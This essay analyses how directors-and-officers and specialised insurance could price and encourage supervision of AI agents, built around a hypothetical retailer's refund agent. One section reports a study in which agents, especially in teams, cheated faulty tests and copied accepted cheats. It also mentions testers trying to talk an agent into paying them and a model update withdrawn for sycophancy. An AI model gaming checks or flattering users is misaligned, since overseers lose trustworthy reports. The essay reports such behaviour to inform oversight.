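
### The missing data

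Insurers say they are cautious because they can't yet price the risk. WTW's *Unveiling the quasi-regulatory landscape* (2025) found that AI liability insurers had difficulty pricing accurately because they lacked claims data. According to Fenwick, insurers also say that AI systems are opaque, that losses are hard to model and that one failure could harm many customers at once. Some respondents to The D&O Diary's survey wanted to see losses and court rulings before changing any policy wording.

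The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Directors and officers insurers have never had much data on any one company, and they are willing to set prices using an underwriter's opinion of the chief executive's character. They also know what a securities suit costs. Chubb advises treating AI as a multiplier of existing insured risks, and Holloway similarly doubts that it creates entirely new kinds of claim. If so, the main unknown is how much agents will increase the frequency of familiar suits. An insurer could estimate that roughly, as it does for other risks.

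A better reason to exclude AI is that a widely used model could lead to many claims at once, so misjudging its risk could threaten the insurer itself.

### Who pays when the policy excludes AI

An exclusion might make companies more careful by leaving them to pay for their own mistakes, or it might just end the insurer's interest in how they use AI. To help judge which is more likely, the table shows who would bear the loss. It uses the retailer's $35 million tower and $5 million retention, and ignores legal bills and any separate Side A policy.

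| Suit over the refund agent | Silent policy | Absolute exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Class action settles for $40 million, retailer solvent (Sides B and C) | Retailer pays $5 million, insurers pay $35 million | Retailer pays $40 million |
| Same settlement, retailer bankrupt (Side A) | Insurers pay $35 million, managers owe $5 million | Managers owe $40 million |
| Derivative suit settles for $10 million, retailer solvent (Side A) | Insurers pay $10 million | Managers owe $10 million |

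In the first row, the exclusion costs the managers nothing directly. Without Side C, the company pays its own share of the settlement, and without Side B, it also covers its managers' share without being reimbursed by the insurer, so shareholders bear the whole loss. In the other two rows, the company can't reimburse the managers, so they are personally exposed. They could not pay $40 million, so investors would in practice settle for much less. A separate Side A policy might still cover the managers if it had no AI exclusion.

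Exclusions strengthen the case that insurance can discipline companies. Under the earlier formula, a retailer with silent cover and a premium that doesn't depend on its behaviour keeps only about a tenth of its incentive to prevent the suit, but it keeps the full incentive if the policy has an exclusion. The refund checks, which cost $500,000, would then save the retailer an average of $800,000 a year, so they would be worth buying without any insurer's encouragement. Germany's compulsory deductible also suggests that managers behave differently when they bear part of a loss, although that rule capped what they paid.

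However, an exclusion can influence only managers who know about it. Fehling and colleagues think officers are likely to overlook these clauses or misjudge their scope. Managers who notice an exclusion may find it easier to have it removed than to improve their supervision, at least while insurers have plenty of capacity.

An exclusion can also distort the choice between agents and people. Suppose employees' bad refunds would create a 6 percent chance each year of the $40 million suit, and an agent would reduce that to 4 percent. Insurance covers the employees' mistakes, so the retailer would pay only the retention if they caused the suit, an average of $300,000 a year. The agent's mistakes are uninsured and would cost the retailer an average of $1.6 million a year. Unless the exclusion comes with a large discount, the retailer has a reason to keep the employees, even though they are more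 likely to cause the suit.

The other reading is right that once an insurer has excluded AI, better refund checks save it almost nothing, and it has little reason to ask about them except to establish that the exclusion applies. Losing the insurer's interest matters little for now, because insurers seldom do more than ask. It would matter more later, because an insurer that excluded AI for lack of data will go on lacking that data if it pays no claims over AI.

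## Can an insurer recognise good supervision of AI agents and reward it enough to matter?

An insurer that covers AI-related claims can make companies more careful only if it can tell good supervision of AI agents from bad, and if good supervision earns a company more than it costs. For now, insurers know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025 and concluded that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little data on it when they sell a policy.

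*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for changing this. Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns one of the standards that the plan compares. The authors disclose this conflict. Other co-authors work for insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which could gain if insurance made businesses more willing to use agents. The plan is for AI insurance in general, so some of it fits directors and officers insurance poorly.

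Trout and colleagues think underwriters are too relaxed. They write that nearly half of the underwriters in the Lloyd's survey thought customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses has a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The underwriters were more confident than that. In the survey, 45 percent of responses called customers' precautions adequate in most cases, another 37 percent called them adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18 percent called them inadequate.

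But the two surveys are hard to compare. The Lloyd's survey drew only 144 responses and covered topics such as bad professional advice and self-driving cars, and many respondents struggled to answer it. The one-in-five figure comes from Deloitte (2026), which surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. A company can supervise a refund agent adequately without calling its governance mature. More worryingly, Deloitte found that 74 percent of companies plan to deploy agents within two years.

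Insurers already carry much of the risk from AI agents. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to these agents may be silent cover, some of it in directors and officers policies (reported in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

### What an underwriter would need to see

Trout and colleagues list dozens of things an underwriter could ask about. The table shows how the ones most closely related to supervision apply to the retailer, and the last column gives a way each could mislead.

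| What to look for | Good evidence at the retailer | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | A list of every system it can read or change | The list describes the original design, and staff have since added permissions |
| Spending and access limits | The payment system blocks any refund above $500 | The limit is only an instruction to the agent, which may not follow it |
| Human approval | Figures for how many refunds people reviewed and how many they rejected | Reviewers approve everything within seconds |
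| Logs | A record of each refund, the reason for it and who approved it | Nobody reads the record |
| Test results | The error rate in a random sample of recent refunds | The tests predate the current model |
| Incident reports | A list of mistakes and near misses, with the time taken to find and reverse each one | The list is short because nobody looked |
| Power to stop the agent | A named person on every shift who has practised doing it | That person needs a manager's permission first |

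In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for financial risks, AIUC suggested measuring how long an institution takes to detect, contain and reverse an agent's errors. This speed may matter more to the retailer's D&O insurer than the number of errors. A bad refund costs $60 if someone catches it the same day, but if bad refunds go unnoticed for two quarters, they can make the retailer's published profits wrong.

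Several of these signs are ambiguous even when the company is honest. If reviewers reject only one refund in a thousand, either the agent is very good or the reviewers have stopped paying attention. The retailer could find out which by planting 50 refunds that it knows to be wrong. The low rejection rate is reassuring if the reviewers catch 45 of them, but if they catch only five, the review is doing little to stop bad refunds.

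Other signs need almost no interpretation. Trout and colleagues describe a security guideline called the rule of two, under which an agent should have at most two of three risky powers: handling input from people the company can't trust, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The retailer's agent reads messages from anyone who claims to be a customer, looks up their orders and pays out money, so it has all three. An underwriter could find this out in one conversation. The usual remedy would be to remove one power, for example by having an employee release the payments.

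Trout and colleagues also suggest asking who manages AI risk, what authority that person has and whether they can explain the main safeguards. These questions should suit directors and officers underwriters, who already judge companies by meeting their managers, though they would have to meet someone closer to the AI agent than the chief financial officer.

### Questionnaires, audits, tests and live data

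A questionnaire is the cheapest way to collect this information and the least reliable. It records a company's practices at one point each year, usually through yes-or-no answers. Companies often answer wrongly because they misunderstand the question or want a better price. The retailer could truthfully answer that employees review large refunds even if each employee approves 400 an hour.

In an audit, an outsider checks the answers against evidence, so its value depends on what evidence is examined. HITRUST, which publishes security standards, has drafted a requirement that people should be able to evaluate an AI system's output and intervene in its actions. One suggested check is to examine the company's policies. An auditor could confirm that the retailer's staff can block a refund without learning whether they ever do.

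Tests produce evidence that the company didn't write. Trout and colleagues describe several kinds, which for the retailer might look like this:

- In a performance evaluation, testers give the agent old refund requests whose right answers they know.
- In red teaming, testers pose as customers and try to talk the agent into paying them.
- In chaos testing, testers feed false information into the system and see whether anything, or anyone, stops the error from spreading.

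The first two measure the agent. Only the third, which resembles planting bad refunds, also measures the people supervising it.

A small test can't prove much about a busy agent. If testers try 300 requests and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. But a rate just under 1 percent would still mean nearly 10,000 bad refunds a year at a retailer that pays a million. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 requests without an error.

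Live data would show an insurer what happens between tests. The company that supplies the model could report which version the retailer uses, how often the agent pays out money and whether the human approval steps take place. An insurer with this data would notice in March that the approvals had stopped. Cyber insurers already get security data from cloud computing companies in a similar way, but Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to reach this stage only after a period of frequent, labour-intensive audits. Even then, the data would not show whether a customer deserved the refund the agent paid.

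Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance as evidence that close attention reduces losses, since the most successful quarter of insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the average. This is weak evidence because they define the most successful quarter by its low payouts, so luck alone would create a gap. In a more useful survey of German businesses, cyber losses rose over four years by about 70 percent at insured companies and about 250 percent across the economy, but companies that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

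Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agents more directly, by using a model's internal activity to score how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. Insurers could then charge more for higher scores. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the method still needs testing. The scores would also leave out most of what the retailer controls, because the same model would presumably get the same score whether the payment system capped its refunds at $500 or $5,000.

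### What the four main standards verify

A recognised standard could spare each insurer from designing its own checks. This comparison of standards draws on work by Trout and colleagues, who say they relied on each standard's published text.

| Standard | Publisher | What it covers | Can an outsider certify a company? | Must the system reach a set score in tests? | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
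| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | How an organisation manages AI of any kind | Yes | No | Every few years |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government agency | Voluntary advice on the risks of any AI | No | No | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | Mainly the security of systems built on language models | Yes | No | Unknown |
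| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Security, safety and reliability of agents that businesses deploy | Yes | Yes, every quarter | Every quarter |

The standards differ most clearly in how they treat invented answers, such as the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot made up and the airline had to honour. ISO 42001 doesn't mention invented answers, but requires a company to define and document how it checks its systems. The NIST framework names the problem and recommends ways to measure and reduce it. STAR for AI has a general requirement to check a system's output. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that compare an answer with its sources, and an agent has to pass outside tests for invented answers.

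AIUC-1 therefore looks the most informative, but its publisher has the most to gain from that conclusion. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. He compares this arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on their own insurance if they certified bad agents. A D&O insurer has less reason to be reassured by this, because AIUC wouldn't pay for a shareholder suit under another insurer's policy.

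The company seeking a certificate also chooses its auditor and decides which agents to include. The Cloud Security Alliance says companies typically start with their riskiest agents, and that the process takes most of them four to eight weeks. During that time AIUC identifies gaps and helps to fix them. This help is useful, but AIUC then assesses the same company it has helped.

Some of the checks do concern supervision. Schellman, an accredited auditor, lists formal approval processes, plans for failures and tests for actions the agent shouldn't take. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an audit of the company's governance, policies and operational controls. But if the retailer bought its agent from a certified supplier, the certificate would cover the supplier's product, and the retailer could still have set the refund limit far too high. Zeltser advises buyers to check which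 agent, tools, model versions and data an audit covered, and whether the supplier also has ISO 42001 certification for the management around the agent.

A D&O underwriter would have further questions, because none of the four standards seems designed to check whether a company is telling investors the truth about its agents, which is the issue in a securities suit. A retailer could hold every available certificate while its annual report describes reviews that the company no longer carries out.

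### Why testing one agent can mislead

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, and an agent that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, while a dishonest one could break the instructions by writing code to pass it.

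When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could see one another's earlier work and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

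An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record still cheated. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the system had not labelled it, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted it.

Suppose the retailer runs 50 refund agents that share a record of past decisions. One agent finds that describing a return as "damaged in delivery" gets it through an automatic check, and the record marks the refund as approved. The other agents may then copy it. A certifier that tests one agent with an empty record would miss this, but an employee who checks a random sample of live refunds would probably catch it. An underwriter should therefore ask what the agents can see of one another's work, and whether staff remove bad decisions from the shared record or only mark them as wrong.

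The retailer's agents might not behave this way, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### When last year's evidence no longer applies

Insurers normally learn what to charge from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for agents, because the data go out of date within months. By AIUC's own estimates, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but use of AI grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. An insurer that relied on the 2023 rate in 2025 would have expected five times as many incidents as occurred. It might also have underestimated how serious they would be, since the worst cases had grown from invented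 refund policies to lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues warn that the underlying data are too noisy for firm conclusions.

The delay is worse for directors and officers insurance because investors may sue long after an agent fails, and the case may take years to settle. By then the company has probably replaced the agent several times. Evidence about supervision should stay useful longer than evidence about a model, because it will still matter whether anybody reads the logs, whichever model the retailer uses next year.

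A supplier can also change a model overnight. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many people found it sycophantic. A refund agent built on a model changed like this might start refunding any customer who insisted, and tests run before the change would not show it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 percent of the market for such models, according to a figure from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures cited by Trout and colleagues. This concentration makes it more likely that many policyholders will claim at once, which insurers already fear, although many developers keep a rival's model as a backup. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* also lists dependence on suppliers among the ways AI changes insured losses.

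This limits how far an insurer can reward one careful customer. The insurer has to charge everyone something for the risk of a shared flaw, and the retailer's checks reduce only the retailer's part of that loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model for now. But an insurer would then have to work out whether the model or the retailer's settings caused a bad refund, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

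### What a 10 percent credit would buy

Even an insurer with perfect information has to offer a company enough money to change its decision. Consider a hypothetical retailer that pays a $1 million premium for $35 million of cover above a $5 million retention. It has a 2 percent chance each year of a $40 million settlement. Having people review most of its AI agent's refunds would cost $1.5 million a year and halve that chance. Its insurers offer to cut the premium by 10 percent, or $100,000, in return for the reviews.

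The review would reduce the expected settlement cost by $400,000 a year, saving the insurers $350,000 and the retailer, through its retention, $50,000. In the earlier incentive formula, (1 − s) + s r, the insured share s is 0.875. The credit returns $100,000 of the insurers' saving to the retailer, so r is about 0.29. This leaves the retailer with 37.5 percent of its original incentive, or $150,000 a year, which is a tenth of what the review costs.

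Even a retailer with no insurance would save only $400,000 in settlements from the review, which isn't enough on its own to justify paying for it. Insurance therefore isn't the main obstacle. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on losses that no policy covers, such as the bad refunds, fines and lost customers. The table shows how large a credit would make the review worthwhile for different amounts of these losses.

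| Other uninsured losses the review prevents each year | Credit needed | Share of the premium | Could the insurers afford it from their $350,000 saving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.45 million | 145% | No, and it exceeds the premium |
| $500,000 | $950,000 | 95% | No |
| $1.1 million | $350,000 | 35% | Only just |
| $1.2 million | $250,000 | 25% | Yes |
| $1.35 million | $100,000 | 10% | Yes |
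| $1.45 million | None | 0% | The review already pays for itself |

The 10 percent credit changes the retailer's decision only if the other savings are between $1.35 million and $1.45 million. If they are lower, the retailer turns the credit down, and if they are higher, the insurers are paying for something the retailer would have done anyway. Suppose the retailer pays a million refunds a year averaging $60, and the review reduces the share of bad refunds by two percentage points. That saves $1.2 million, so a 10 percent credit would be too small, but a 25 percent credit would be enough.

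Credits of that size exist in other kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25 percent for good cybersecurity, 15 to 25 percent for American anaesthetists who adopted recommended safety practices, and up to about 40 percent for nuclear plants with good engineering reports. In directors and officers insurance, a 35 percent credit for one control would use up nearly all of the 40 percent that underwriters can reportedly take off for their entire assessment of a company. Every insurer in the tower would also have to take part, because the primary insurer, with $15 million at stake, would save only $150,000 from the review.

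The $1 million premium is probably too high. At the median rate in Core's Canadian study, $35 million of cover would cost about $180,000, and a 10 percent credit would be worth $18,000. Those Canadian prices are more than thirty years old, so a large American retailer could easily pay several times as much. But a 10 percent credit would cover a $1.5 million review only if the premium were at least $15 million.

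### Paying for cheaper checks

A 10 percent credit looks much better if the insurer asks the retailer to review only a random sample of refunds, which is cheaper. Suppose the $1.5 million pays for 20 reviewers at $75,000 each, and a review takes three minutes. One reviewer could then check about 36,000 refunds a year, enough to estimate the agent's error rate for the year to within about a tenth of a percentage point. A jump from 1 percent to 3 percent would be obvious within two or three weeks.

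One reviewer can't stop most bad refunds, but can keep them from going unnoticed for two quarters, the delay that leads to the shareholder suit. The $100,000 credit would more than cover the reviewer's pay. The insurers would break even if sampling reduced the yearly chance of the suit from 2 percent to about 1.7 percent. Sampling wouldn't help much with a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting the order database. Limits on access protect better against that.

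The insurer still has to recognise which companies really do the sampling. Suppose 90 percent of retailers with real sampling pass its assessment, but so do half of those with only good paperwork. Real sampling then raises a retailer's expected credit from $50,000 to $90,000, and that $40,000 gain alone no longer justifies a $75,000 reviewer. A weak test can therefore make a credit ineffective even when it would otherwise be large enough, and it gives companies a reason to spend the money on paperwork.

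### Pressure that doesn't depend on price

Companies may care more about having cover than about a small change in its price. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry research group, surveyed 600 people who make or influence their companies' insurance decisions in six countries. According to Trout and colleagues, more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent extra for cover against the risks of generative AI. People often overstate what they would pay, but a company willing to pay that much extra is unlikely to reorganise its refund department for a 10 percent discount, though it might do so to avoid losing cover.

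Trout and colleagues propose two rounds of audits, with time in between for the company to fix what the auditor found. A company that fixed nothing could face a higher premium or a refusal to renew. If every insurer refused, the retailer's managers would risk their own savings in a bankruptcy, and $1.5 million for reviewers might seem cheap. If another insurer offered the same price, the refusal would mean little more than some paperwork and extra work for the retailer's broker. Trout and colleagues accept that competition weakens underwriters in this way. They think cyber insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, much earlier if they had agreed on minimum requirements.

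Insurers eventually made multi-factor authentication a common requirement, which shows that they can succeed in demanding controls that are fairly cheap and easy to verify. A payment system that blocks refunds above $500 and a tested way to switch off the agent are similar controls. Careful human review is neither cheap nor easy to verify, so an insurer would find it much harder to insist on.

An insurer's questions can also improve supervision without any threat. If the insurer asks on the renewal form who can stop the refund agent and when they last tried, somebody at the retailer has to find out before the finance chief signs it. This will help most where managers have never thought about the matter, but it will do little where they have thought about it and decided to save the money.

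Under the Boeing ruling, a report to the board that reviewers missed 45 of 50 planted refunds might still count as a routine business problem, but a report that the hiring agent is rejecting applicants unlawfully would not, and directors could not safely ignore it. A test that could reveal unlawful conduct would therefore influence directors more than any discount in the table, provided the company's lawyers let anyone commission it.

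## Reforms to this insurance, and the case for using other policies

Premiums are private, managers almost never pay out of their own pockets, companies seldom change insurers, and insurers rarely set conditions on how a company supervises its AI agents. Each of these problems has a proposed remedy. A more radical proposal is to leave directors and officers insurance as it is and rely on policies that pay directly for an agent's mistakes.

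### Publishing the premium

Griffith (2006), in *Uncovering a Gatekeeper*, proposed that the SEC make companies publish the insurer's name and the premium, limit and retention for each type of cover. Companies have no incentive to do this voluntarily. Verstein adds that the SEC could require this disclosure without a new law. Luo and Krivogorsky (2017), in *The materiality of directors' and officers' insurance information*, argue that the information meets existing SEC criteria for disclosure.

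Publication would help the retailer's own board. Its directors may know that the premium is $1.4 million, but they can't tell whether that is the market price or a penalty for bad management. If they saw that similar retailers paid $1.1 million for the same limit, they and the shareholders would have a reason to ask why. Researchers would also get the American prices they lack.

Canada has made companies publish these details since at least the early 1990s, but the Canadian studies described earlier, which rely on this information, found that companies with more cover took somewhat more risk. Those studies don't show how the same companies would have behaved without publication, so it may have helped a little.

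Published prices can also mislead. Verstein, who supports publication, points out that policies vary, so a low premium may only mean narrow cover. A company could also lower its published directors and officers premium by paying the same insurer more for other cover, such as property insurance. If the retailer accepted an AI exclusion in return for a discount, its shareholders would see the premium fall and might think the insurer approved of its management. Companies would therefore need to publish their main exclusions too.

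Companies might object that if they publish their coverage limit, investors' lawyers will know how much to demand. Those lawyers usually learn the limit anyway, because federal court rules require defendants to hand over their insurance policies during a lawsuit. But publication would let lawyers look for well-insured companies before suing.

### Making managers pay part of the loss

Managers pay a personal deductible out of their own money, whereas the company pays a higher premium, even if that premium is made public. Germany's experience suggests that a personal deductible can change behaviour. It also works even if the insurer knows nothing about AI agents.

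The incentive is stronger than it looks from the sums involved, because managers can reduce their own risk with shareholders' money. Suppose a derivative suit over the refund agent settles for $10 million and the responsible executive has to pay 10 percent. If refund checks cut the yearly chance of that suit from 2 percent to 1 percent, they save the executive an average of $10,000 a year. The checks cost $500,000, but the company pays for them, so the executive has a financial reason to approve them.

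This is also the best argument against the reform. The same executive would have just as much reason to approve checks that cost $5 million and worked no better, or to ban the agent even if it made fewer mistakes than employees do. A cap like Germany's limits the executive's fear, but shareholders still pay for the caution. Verstein mentions Merritt Fox's harsher proposal to end this insurance for certain securities violations. That would make managers more careful, but it would also raise the risk of excessive caution.

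A deductible would work only if American law changed, because managers could otherwise insure it privately, as German executives can, and the company could often reimburse them in a class action. The deductible also fits derivative suits, which are claims against managers, better than class actions, where the company and its insurers normally pay one sum for everyone. Because a settlement contains no finding of fault, someone would have to decide which manager owes the 10 percent. Limiting the rule to senior officers would at least spare outside directors, who know less about the AI agent and might otherwise refuse to serve.

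### Forcing companies to change insurers

Verstein proposes to remedy passive insurance by limiting how long an insurer has to recoup a claim payment from the same customer. A company could keep an insurer for at most five years and then couldn't return to it for another five. The rule would apply to excess insurers as well as the primary one.

In Verstein's example, a passive insurer charges $600,000 a year when the fair price is $1 million, and then has to pay a $20 million claim. The less time it has left with the customer, the more it must charge to get its money back.

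| Years left with the customer | Yearly premium the passive insurer needs |
|---|---|
| 20 | $1 million |
| 4 | $4.85 million |
| 2 | $9.1 million |
| 1 | $17.6 million |
| None | It can't recover the money |

Managers would struggle to defend paying $4.85 million for cover that a rival sells for $1 million, so many would switch insurers. An insurer that expected this would have to assess a customer's risk before the first claim. Verstein also considers whether a company could alternate between two friendly insurers, each collecting its debt when its turn came again. An insurer that started at $1 million would have to raise the premium by 73 percent a year to recover $20 million in five years, which even a compliant board might question.

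No country seems to have made companies change insurers regularly, so Verstein relies on evidence from diplomats, politicians and auditors. Since 2002, American law has required the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over to someone else after five years. Verstein cites an experiment in which auditors were more likely to report a misstatement when they were about to rotate off, and a study that linked partner rotation to more restatements. But the audit firm can stay when the partner leaves, and changing insurers is more like changing audit firms. In 2003, Congress's audit office reported a consensus that the costs of forcing companies to change audit firms would exceed the benefits, though much of the European Union requires it.

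Kevin LaCroix, who had spent nearly 40 years in the industry, replied in The D&O Diary that nobody in the business would recognise Verstein's picture of "excessive loyalty" between insurers and customers. His practical objections are strong. A big company's tower may already include almost every insurer willing to cover it, which leaves nobody to take over. Banks, technology companies and drug developers have only a handful of possible primary insurers, and a newly listed company may have just one. A company in the middle of a lawsuit would have to leave the insurer handling the claim, and that insurer would then have little reason to be helpful.

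LaCroix wrote during the pandemic, when prices were rising sharply and insurers were turning customers away. Switching would be easier in 2026, with so many insurers competing, but a permanent rule would also have to work the next time coverage is scarce.

LaCroix also disputes the theory behind the reform, saying that insurers care about their results across all customers, not about recovering their losses from each one. If so, rotation would end a practice that is already rare. The Canadian finding that a past lawsuit raised a company's premium by about 18 percent fits this view. On a $1.4 million premium, that is $252,000 a year, so recovering a $20 million claim would take about 80 years. This is a rough test, since many of the Canadian lawsuits may have cost the insurer little.

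Earlier in his career, LaCroix tried what academics recommend by running an underwriting programme that helped companies avoid securities suits. Lawyers and executives praised its manual. The programme needed experienced staff, so its costs were high, but it had to match or beat its rivals' prices. Rivals told buyers they could have cheaper insurance without the extra demands. LaCroix couldn't show that the advice reduced claims by enough to pay for itself, although the experiment may have ended too soon to tell. Choosing the right customers and charging them the right price mattered more than the advice.

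His experience suggests that insurers don't know which precautions to demand, and rotation would only give them a stronger motive to find out. Rotation would clearly help in one way with AI agents, because a new insurer normally asks whether anyone at the company knows of facts that could lead to a claim, a question that insurers often skip at renewal. The retailer's finance chief would have to check with whoever runs the refund agent. But an insurer could get the same answer more easily by asking every year and promising to keep covering claims that arise from whatever the company discloses. A forced switch might also leave the retailer with an AI exclusion that its old insurer hadn't demanded.

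### Conditions for AI agents

An insurer could instead tie the policy's terms to particular controls, for example by lowering the retention for a company whose controls pass an independent test. The table is based on the assumptions that the retailer's control cuts the yearly chance of the $40 million settlement from 4 percent to 2 percent and that the premium doesn't change.

| Retention without a tested control | Retention with one | What the control saves the retailer in an average year |
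|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $100,000 |
| $5 million | $2.5 million | $150,000 |
| $10 million | $5 million | $300,000 |

A higher retention for companies without the control works better than a lower one for companies that have it. The lower retention also leaves the careful company with less to lose from the next failure. None of these savings would pay for checking refunds at $500,000 a year, but the $300,000 would easily pay for an employee to check a sample, if sampling worked as well.

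The insurer could wait for a claim and then ask for proof that the control was working when the trouble started, so it wouldn't have to inspect every customer. The retailer would then have a reason to keep the control running after renewal. The condition should affect only Sides B and C. Otherwise, a director could lose personal protection because someone in customer service had switched off the control.

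A rival insurer could undermine this reform by offering the $5 million retention with no conditions. In 2002, the law professor Joseph Grundfest remarked that directors and officers insurers could easily insist on auditors they approve of but don't. Verstein, quoting the remark twenty years later, still found it apt. An insurer that required an approved tester for AI agents would face the same competition. Shareholders also bear the retention, so managers would feel it much less than a personal deductible.

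Regulators could at least make every insurer state whether its policies cover AI. Trout and colleagues want them to set a date for ending silent AI cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the think tank CSIS, recommends the same. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the study. From 2019, Lloyd's told its insurers to say whether each policy covered cyber risks. Once an insurer has promised to cover AI, it has to think about the price. But CSIS accepts that a deadline would also produce some new exclusions, as it did for cyber. In directors and officers insurance, where AI exclusions are still rare, a deadline could therefore do more harm than good.

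### Insuring the agent's mistakes directly

All these reforms try to influence an insurer that pays only after a long series of events: the agent makes mistakes that go unnoticed, the company misleads investors, the share price falls, and investors sue and get some money. The strongest case for treating directors and officers insurance as the wrong tool is the comparison with an insurer that would pay for the bad refunds themselves. That insurer would see losses every month, so it could learn which checks work and charge the retailer according to its record, as workers' compensation insurers do with injuries. It could also cover family-owned companies, which have no public investors to sue them, and customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses.

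One such policy, Munich Re's aiSure, has been on sale since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on how well an AI system should perform, and the policy pays if it does worse. The retailer and its insurer might agree that the agent should get no more than 1 percent of refunds wrong. If the agent handled a million refunds a year averaging $60 and got 3 percent wrong, the extra mistakes would cost $1.2 million. To settle that claim, the insurer or the retailer would have to measure the error rate, which good supervision of the agent also requires.

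CSIS describes several other specialised products.

| Policy | What it covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false or inaccurate output, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | AI agents | Up to $50 million; the customer needs AIUC-1 certification, with outside tests every quarter |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies; on sale since January 2026 |
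| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | Tampering with a model's data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

Some ordinary insurers are offering AI cover, while others are moving to exclude it. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance before offering cover. But more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and in July ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialised market will grow as it did for cyber.

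The limits of $25 million to $50 million are about what the retailer buys in directors and officers cover, and far more than a year of bad refunds would cost, though they are small beside the largest AI lawsuits. Eligibility is a bigger problem, because AXA XL's addition excludes companies that use somebody else's model, as the retailer probably does. The retailer can't expect to recover much from its supplier either. CSIS cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute showing that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at 12 months of the customer's fees.

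Many companies that deploy AI may also see no reason to buy these policies. Much of the demand comes from companies that sell AI and want to reassure wary business customers (Trout 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). For example, AIUC's best-known policyholder, ElevenLabs, sells AI voices. A retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds may have less reason to buy, because its shoppers are unlikely to ask whether the agent is insured.

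Insuring bad refunds could also make the retailer less careful about them. In the earlier example, having people review most refunds cost $1.5 million a year and prevented $1.2 million in bad refunds that no policy covered. That saving was by far the retailer's biggest reason to consider the reviews. If a new policy paid 90 percent of those losses at a fixed premium, the saving would shrink to $120,000. A specialised insurer therefore has to inspect the agent and base the premium on what it finds, or it will make supervision worse. AIUC's quarterly tests are a start, although they assess the agent more than the people supervising it.

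Even a good specialised policy would leave a gap, because the products CSIS describes concern what AI systems do, not what directors tell investors about them. The retailer's false statement that employees review every refund above $500 would still be a matter for its directors and officers insurer. But if AIUC or Munich Re had tested the refund agent with its own money at stake, that insurer could ask for the results instead of paying for another inspection.

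### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the best test of this third position because it covers the harm fairly directly and people once expected it to improve security. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand it, hoping insurers would identify the best safeguards and give discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the market grew but did little to make computer systems safer.

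Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so companies with better security seldom paid less. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used multi-factor authentication but not that the company had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

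In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect the same with AI agents that order unwanted supplies or send money to the wrong place. Few of these failures become public, and experts don't agree on how to prevent them. Insurers would need technical staff to inspect each system, while brokers and customers would press them to keep the process quick.

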